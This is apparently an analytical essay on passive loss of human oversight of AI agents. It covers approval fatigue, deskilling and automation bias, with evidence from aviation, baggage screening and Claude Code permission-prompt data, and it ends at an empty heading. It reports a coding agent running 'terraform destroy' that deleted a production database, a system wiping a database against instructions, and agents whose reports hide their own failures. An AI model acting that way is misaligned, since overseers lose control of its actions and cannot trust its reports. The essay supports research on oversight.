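# Measuring passive loss of human control over AI: deference, lost skill and weakened oversight

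## What passive loss of control means and what would count as evidence of it

Passive loss of control over artificial intelligence occurs when people stop overseeing an AI system effectively, even though the system does nothing to undermine their oversight, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. People may approve its work without examining it, lose the skill to judge it, or receive more of it than they can check. The problem has become pressing with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long series of steps, such as editing files and running commands, and ask a person for permission along the way.

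A small, well-documented case involves the software engineer Alexey Grigorev. Fortune (2026) reported that he was using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to update a website, and that a setup mistake on a new laptop had made it hard to distinguish the live site from duplicates that were safe to delete. In his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev recalls that partway through a clean-up, the agent said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that removes the cloud infrastructure created with a tool called Terraform. The agent's stated reason was that Terraform had created these resources, so deleting them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought that looked logical and let the command run, still believing that it would delete only the new duplicates. Then he found his course platform down. The command had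 deleted the database, which held years of course data, and the network and servers around it. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and wrote afterwards that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

The agent sent Grigorev a message in plain English before the deletion, and he could have stopped it, so this was not a case of an AI evading a human. He read a short reason for the command, but he needed to know what the command would delete.

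### Active and passive loss

The usual reference for the distinction between active and passive loss of control is the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by an international expert panel led by Yoshua Bengio. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and then don't oversee them. The panel gave several causes. The decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee meaningfully, or to have much reason to try. People may trust the system strongly and face no requirement to check it. Competing companies and governments may also delegate more than they would otherwise choose to. On trust, the panel drew on research into automation bias, the tendency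 to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

After drawing this distinction, the panel spent the rest of its discussion on the active kind and remarked that the passive kind had received "particularly limited study". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions passive loss of control only in a footnote, which describes broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance. The footnote refers to a separate section on human autonomy, which covers automation bias and fading skills. The main definition also changed. In 2025, loss of control meant that there was "no clear path to regaining control", while in 2026 it means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

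According to the 2026 panel, active loss of control would require systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The panel judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough. That judgement gives no reassurance about passive loss, which requires only the deployment. In Grigorev's case, a fairly ordinary agent with permission to delete things and a user who trusted it were enough. Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities therefore can't detect passive loss, which requires testing the people who use the systems.

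### Whether a slow decline counts

Researchers disagree about whether a gradual, recoverable decline in oversight deserves the name "loss of control" at all. At Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. They placed these on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic damage as a stand-in for both. Three grades came out of this:

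- **Deviation** covers limited harm that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

Stix and colleagues don't count deviation as loss of control. They set the border between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took this figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted it for inflation.

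The loss of Grigorev's database falls far below that line. Stix and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a coding system wiped a production database against instructions, and class it as deviation. A gradual decline in oversight fits their scheme even less well, because it isn't an event. A reviewer who has stopped reading does no damage until a bad output arrives, so until then there is no harm to measure. They also leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain. Yet they concede that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to pinpoint when control was lost, and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse. Their scheme also rates harm by its persistence, and harm will last longer when the people who could interrupt it have stopped looking or have forgotten how to judge what they see. A decline in oversight therefore doesn't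 qualify under the scheme, but it plausibly makes the next accident more severe.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) contains a test for a different purpose, scoring individual agent runs. A run counts as loss of control if the agent ever executes an action outside the set its operator has authorised, the action changes the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An auditor can check all this from records, without guessing at the agent's intentions. But the test is unsuitable for measuring passive loss. If clicking "approve" authorises an action, then an action approved unread still counts as authorised, and the more freely people approve, the fewer losses of control the test will detect.

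*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control gradually, and disruption alone can cause the loss without any AI gaining control. A slow decline in oversight clearly counts, but so do many other things. The definition covers everything people care about, from the food supply to friendships, and it is hard to see how a company deploying an AI agent would track all of that.

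Safety engineering offers a definition that is easier to work with. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries. An analyst models an operation as a loop in which a controller (here, a person) sends commands to a process (here, one that contains an AI) and receives feedback about it through sensors. The controller must keep the process within stated safety constraints, and loss of control means that the process has left them.

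Barrett and colleagues, following Leveson, observe that a control loop can become inadequate well before anything fails, for example when an organisation grows complacent because it has had no accidents, or when the operator's mental picture of the process goes out of date. Such weaknesses accumulate until some trigger exposes several of them together. They also list ways control can fail when the AI works as intended: the person is too slow for it, depends on it too heavily to switch it off, or drops a safeguard after a period that was free of incidents only by luck. Regular audits can detect these weaknesses as "weak signals" before an accident.

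Read this way, passive loss of control is a condition of the loop, and an auditor can look for it on a day when nothing has gone wrong. (Gradual disempowerment, the idea that whole societies could slide out of human influence, is a related worry on a much larger scale.)

### Four abilities, and why presence shows none of them

For measurement purposes, human oversight is a responsible person's ability to notice, understand, stop and reverse what a system does. Grigorev noticed the command, since it was on his screen, but didn't understand what it would delete. He could have stopped it, but he could reverse the deletion only with outside help, which he was lucky to get.

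Sterz, a computer scientist, and her co-authors from law, philosophy and psychology arrived at a similar list from another direction. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. Their answer has four conditions:

| Condition in Sterz and colleagues | What it requires | Closest of the four abilities |
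|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | Stop, reverse |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the remedy | Notice, understand |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task | None directly |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | None directly |

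The lists differ in the last two rows. Abilities describe what a person could do, and Sterz and colleagues add conditions that determine whether the person will do it. Passive loss of control often begins when those conditions fail. They give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles with a working stop button and a screen that displays everything. The oversight is still ineffective because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which suits measurement, but they don't specify how much is enough in a given setting.

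A person's formal presence in the process doesn't establish any of this. A log entry showing that somebody clicked "approve" doesn't show that they noticed or understood anything. What a reviewer can understand depends on which stage of the process they review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single command. The power to stop the system may be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Using that power may also carry a penalty. If reviewers have to file a report to justify overriding the system, some will let through an output they know is wrong. And approval comes before the action, so it can't show whether anyone could undo the result. The survey recommends measuring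 detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and recovery instead of treating an approval button as sufficient evidence of oversight. The same gap between formal presence and effective oversight affects the legal duties of oversight that many governments now impose.

### Three routes to the same condition

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them, and they discuss three mechanisms. The paper is a position paper and a review of other people's studies, so it establishes more about how the effect might arise than about how large it is.

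In rubber-stamp approval, an agent's user approves prompt after prompt to keep the work moving, and after a while stops paying close attention to what the prompts contain. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. It can happen even when the user still has the skill to review the prompts well.

Deskilling is a decline in a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. In 1983 she described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most. A deskilled reviewer can miss errors even when reading every line carefully.

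Agents can also generate steps and results faster than a person can review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that when agents take long chains of actions, approving each one "becomes impossible". It proposes placing human decisions at points chosen according to risk, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but the evidence for relaxing them is the agent's record, and a good record also leads people to stop checking, so Barrett and colleagues' warning about quiet spells applies here.

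The routes need different measurements. The measure of rubber-stamping is whether reviewers catch errors in the normal flow of work. For deskilling, it is how well people do the task with the AI switched off. For excess output, it is review coverage, the share of output that a person has examined closely enough to be able to reject it. The remedies also differ, since a rest break may help a tired approver but not someone facing ten times more code than anyone could read.

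### Scoring a reviewer

Automation bias and automation complacency, two terms from psychology, are easy to confuse. Automation bias concerns how people respond when a machine gives advice or gives none. The 2026 safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely because it has rarely failed. Sterz and colleagues note that this can be rational, since it frees people to attend to other things, and that it can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness" if nothing bad happens for long enough.

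The two look alike in a record of decisions because both end with a person accepting something they should have refused. Any review has four possible outcomes. The numbers below are for an imaginary careful reviewer who sees 1,000 outputs, 10 of them bad.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is good (990)** | Correct approval: 980 | False rejection: 10 |
| **Output is bad (10)** | Miss: 1 | Detection: 9 |

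The detection rate is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false rejection rate is the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 10 out of 990, or about 1%. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 98.1%.

A colleague who approves everything unread has an approval rate of 100%, less than two points above the excellent reviewer's, and a detection rate of zero. When bad outputs are rare, the approval rate barely distinguishes an excellent reviewer from one who reads nothing, yet it is the number that software records most easily. The detection rate is also insufficient on its own. Someone who rejects half of everything by coin toss will catch about half of the bad outputs, and only the false rejection rate, also about half, reveals that they are guessing.

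The bottom row is the hardest to fill in, because in ordinary work nobody knows how many bad outputs the reviewer missed. One way to find out is a planted test, in which an evaluator slips a known bad item harmlessly into the normal flow of work to see whether the reviewer catches it. A single round of these tests shows only how often reviewers catch bad items at that time. To show a loss, the evaluator also needs an earlier result or a comparable group that works without the AI. Even a clear fall in the catch rate doesn't settle whether people were wrong to rely on the AI, since deference can be warranted where good evidence shows that the AI is the more reliable judge.

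The evaluator also has to rule out deception. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose reports conceal the agents' own failures. A reviewer who reads such a report attentively and approves the work hasn't been careless, so the miss is closer to active loss of control. An evaluator who plants an error knows what information the reviewer had and can tell whether the reviewer could have found it.

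## Pilots and airport screeners: how people monitor machines that rarely fail

Research on how people supervise reliable machines began in factories, cockpits and airport checkpoints, decades before there were AI agents to supervise. The usual starting point is Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers industrial plants where a computer runs the process while a human operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. It also draws examples from the flight deck.

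She argues that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator therefore does the remaining tasks, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings above and below its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may have become a beginner again. This loss of skill matters more because people take over when the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual to control.

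Taking over also requires knowledge. Bainbridge pointed out that people easily recall only what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

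Bainbridge doubted that operators could monitor automation well, citing vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the engineers thought inadequate.

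Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't feasible. She added that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is somewhat less efficient. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

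This argument draws on scattered studies and doesn't estimate how much skill or attention people lose. Its description has remained accurate, though. A later reassessment, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Complacency and bias in simulated flight

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the experimenters recorded whether participants caught them. For some participants, the routine detected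 a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine performed at a constant level were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in performance. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so a good record can't be the whole explanation, and the constancy itself seems to have made people less attentive.

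The effect also depended on participants having other tasks. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This is a problem for tests that give overseers only one task, because a reviewer may score well on such a test and then miss the same errors at work, where other tasks compete for their attention.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computerised aid with people who had none. Skitka described the experiment in more detail in a report to NASA, *Automation*. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes and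 that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six of these it stayed silent, and a participant who then missed the event made an *omission error*. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. On the other six, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and following that advice was a *commission error*. Participants made an average of 3.92 commission errors in six opportunities (65%), and only one participant made none.

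The published abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over the whole session the aided group did better:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed (by subtraction) | 5.64 | 11.83 |
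| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses and lost them about 6. If a mistake on one of the 12 does more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid did net harm; otherwise, it helped. An average accuracy figure can't settle this, because it doesn't show how large the loss was or where it occurred.

By their own account, these participants did not trust the aid blindly. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They followed it anyway, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor guide to what they did.

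In a further experiment with crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that two people made both kinds of error as often as one. This is probably because a warning can teach people to check a recommendation, but nothing prompts them to check when the machine gives no alert. Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the field in 2010 and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The conclusion about training is a little too strong, since training did reduce commission errors in the experiment with crews.

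### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Deskilling has to be studied in professionals, because students with ten minutes of practice have no skill to lose. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

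Hand-flying held up fairly well. The experimenters counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or fully off the scale of the course indicator. During arrival and approach, taking away the autopilot made no significant difference, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the aids off. The exception came when pilots broke off a landing and climbed away. In this busy phase, partial automation led to more speed errors than less automation did. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments when they flew by hand while following a display that told them how to steer, against 2 of 32 when they flew without that display.

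The pilots did much worse at navigation. On a modern airliner, a flight management computer stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

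To test diagnosis, Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the warnings that announce instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilot remarked that something was wrong | Pilot checked other instruments | Pilot diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
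| False airspeed on every display | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong. Had the experimenters scored only that, they would have judged the pilots excellent monitors. The failures came afterwards, in checking, understanding and responding. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Pilots who reported practising puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots rehearse only a few familiar failures in such training.

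The airspeed fault resembles the one that preceded the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. According to the French accident investigators' final report, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall that they never identified. The two co-pilots had no training in flying the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The accident shows that such a failure can happen and can be fatal, but a single crash can't show that automation had eroded the crew's skill, because nobody knows how the same crew would have done after years of hand-flying.

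The simulator results have a milder version of the same weakness. Casner and colleagues measured unaided performance once, without an earlier score for the same pilots or a comparison group that had flown without computers. The before-and-after evidence comes from a 1971 experiment that they describe, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills survived, and mental skills such as recalling procedures and tracking position declined significantly. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas the 747 pilots had been flying with automation for years. The similar pattern makes deskilling a plausible explanation without proving it. (Researchers studying colonoscopy have since tried to measure the decline directly.)

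About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers infer that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer works. They may be right, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation could equally arise because weaker navigators find it harder to follow along.

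The reassuring half of the result also needs qualifying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The result most likely differs from Casner's because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, while the later study averaged how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path. A pass/fail test can therefore miss a decline in skill for years.

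Aviation regulators already account for some of the skill that pilots lose through disuse. Under the American rules as Casner and colleagues summarised them, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which is more mentally demanding, after six months of inactivity. Yet such rules can miss disuse caused by automation, because hours flown with a computer don't measure skill without it. The 747 pilots had flown 623 hours on average in the previous year, and none had used that time to practise navigating by beacon without the computer.

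### Rare weapons and planted ones

A conventional airport X-ray machine shows an image of each bag but makes no recommendation, so a screener decides whether the bag can pass. The job still resembles approving an AI agent's actions, because nearly every item is harmless and the screener is there to catch the rare exception.

People are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

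When targets are rare, searchers seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting one and to give up the search sooner, according to Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second change with eye-tracking evidence that searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Hits and false alarms both fall. Someone reviewing a machine's work would therefore catch a smaller share of its errors and wrongly reject a smaller share of its correct work, so a manager who saw only the drop in wrongful rejections might think the reviewer was improving.

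The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a phone game about baggage screening. The game had 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players found those 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Each tenfold increase in how often an item appeared raised the detection rate by a similar amount.

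Airports test their screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts the X-ray image of a fictional weapon into the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier figures of about 80% to 90%.

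Those scores are hard to reconcile with the miss rates "as high as" 95% that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites for baggage screeners. The 95% seems to come from press reports of undercover tests at American airports, in which agents tried to get forbidden items past the whole checkpoint, so it isn't a fair measure of how well screeners read X-rays. But the projection scores could also be inflated, for several reasons. A pasted image can have visible flaws that give it away, and the European researchers were concerned enough to use 600 projected images from 14 machines and 51 professional screeners to find out how common such flaws were. The software can insert only the weapons in its library, which screeners may learn to recognize. Inserting fictional weapons also makes weapons less rare, so the test reduces the rarity whose effect it is supposed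 to measure.

Some airports also did not report their projection results. In *Aviation Security*, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, charted the share of airports with unreported results in each year from 2009 to 2014.

Researchers dispute how far the rarity effect holds among trained staff. One objection is that laboratory participants get into a rhythm of answering "nothing there" and press the key too fast. Participants caught such slips when experimenters let them correct their last answer, and a professional who can call a bag back might do the same. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that haste explains the effect in some circumstances, but maintains that the effect can still occur in trained radiologists and security officers.

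Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes the most direct evidence on screeners, a study in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport officers five sets of X-rayed bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected a larger share of them when they were common, and the improvement carried over into the fifth set. For radiologists, Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* includes a researcher's estimate that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening, but this is a guess based on cases chosen for a study. Trained people probably miss targets more often when targets are rare, but nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the effect in routine work, and the officers Wolfe tested were new to the job.

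The carry-over suggests that bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, could improve detection. Of seven measures that Wolfe and colleagues tried in another set of experiments, only this one did, and it also raised false alarms. Adding a common type of target didn't help people find a rare type, and neither did having two people search together. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* likewise found that inserting known targets did no better than screening every image twice. Planted items are therefore better established for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

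### From cockpits to AI agents

People who supervise AI agents work under most of the conditions that produced these errors. They are usually busy with something else while the agent runs, and most of what it proposes is fine. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer is often also the user, who wants the job finished and delays their own work by refusing a step. Airport screeners don't have that conflict, at least not with each bag.

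The error rates transfer less well to AI. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were right and could see at a glance whether the aid was wrong, and a 747 pilot can check a second altimeter. Someone reviewing a long piece of code or text often has no such reference because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, there may be no single correct answer to compare it with. Checking properly can take as long as doing the work, which gives people a better reason to skip it than the students had.

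Cockpit automation is also narrow and fairly predictable, so a trainer can list most of its failures and rehearse them. Agents are useful because they can work out for themselves how to do a task, but this also means nobody can list in advance everything they might do wrong. Any library of planted errors will therefore be incomplete, and given what Mitroff and Biggs found, a good score on familiar errors may be a poor predictor of how well someone catches unfamiliar ones. Experimenters have nonetheless begun to adapt the method by planting dangerous commands among a coding agent's requests for permission.

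Forty years ago, Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Threat image projection mostly avoids this problem, since a fictional gun in an X-ray image doesn't make the machine seem faulty. But a planted bad command looks like the agent's own mistake, so users will overestimate how often the agent errs unless the evaluator reveals the test afterwards.

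Pilots and screeners differ from people who oversee AI agents most in the rules they work under. Pilots must hold licences, repeat their tests and fly regularly to keep their privileges. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that international rules require recurrent training for baggage screeners. Most people who approve an agent's commands face no such requirements. Casner and colleagues cautioned that their encouraging result on hand-flying assumes that pilots mastered the skill before it was automated, and that cutting back early training could invalidate the result. A programmer who has worked with agents from the first day may never have mastered the work without them, in which case a test for lost skill would find no decline.

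## Permission prompts in Claude Code: approvals tested with planted dangerous commands

A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse a coding agent's action, such as deleting a folder or uploading code, before it runs. In Claude Code, the agent Grigorev was using when he lost his database, the permission mode determines which actions need approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews such actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges dangerous. In bypass mode, almost everything runs without review, so the company recommends it only on isolated machines. Users can also write allow-rules, which let a given kind of command run without a prompt.

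Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues for the change using usage data suggesting that many people had stopped reading the permission prompts, and an experiment that planted dangerous commands among the prompts.

### Why people approve nearly everything

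Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, gave the figure as 93%, and neither account explains the difference. Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were very broad. Some 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can also delete files or send data.

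The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people still saw. It excludes sessions in bypass mode, where users in effect accept everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that an agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate when approvals are a formality.

The usual explanation is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering prompt after prompt. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to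 save time.

Fatigue doesn't seem to be confined to careless people. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types. The survey can't establish causation, but it gives little reason to think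 that hearing about incidents makes people review prompts more closely.

Some prompts are also hard to judge however carefully a person reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had switched prompts off, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Grigorev's "terraform destroy" prompt was of this kind. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny.

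### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively. The number alone doesn't support that. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are bad, *h* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Then:

**share of prompts rejected = p·h + (1 − p)·f**

The first term counts the bad actions that people rightly refuse, and the second counts the good actions they wrongly refuse. An approval rate of 97% fixes only the total, at 3%. Suppose that 1% of actions are bad, so that 10,000 prompts include 100 bad ones. Two very different reviewers then produce the same approval rate:

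| | Poor reviewer | Good reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (*h*) | 13.6% | 90% |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Bad actions refused | 14 | 90 |
| Good actions refused | 286 | 210 |
| Total refused | 300 | 300 |
| **Bad actions approved** | **86** | **10** |

The poor reviewer lets through more than eight times as many bad actions, but the approval rate doesn't show this difference. The rate would be more informative if bad actions were common. If 10% of actions were bad and people refused only 3% of all actions, they could catch at most 30% of the bad ones. But when bad actions are rarer than refusals, as they probably are in everyday coding, a 97% approval rate is compatible with any detection rate from zero to 100%.

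Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual actions. The same caution applies here, because people may reject a safe plan when they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous ones. It does suggest that they are reading the plans. This is consistent with logs of real coding-agent sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), where the step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of an agent's tool calls (the individual actions it takes) but 14.7% of the last calls in a turn. The researchers interpret this as users often stepping in just before execution. Users see plans less often than commands, and plans concern what the user wants, which probably makes them easier to engage with. But plans leave out details that could include a dangerous command.

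A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code as they gained experience. In the same repositories, approval of pull requests written by humans fell, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

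Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. In the formula, approvals rise if agents make fewer mistakes (a lower *p*), if reviewers catch fewer of them (a lower *h*) or if reviewers refuse less good code (a lower *f*). Only a lower *h* is a loss of oversight. The fall in comments doesn't show which of these happened, because better code also needs fewer comments. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that doesn't show it either, because most of the delay was probably time spent in a queue.

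### One dangerous command per tester

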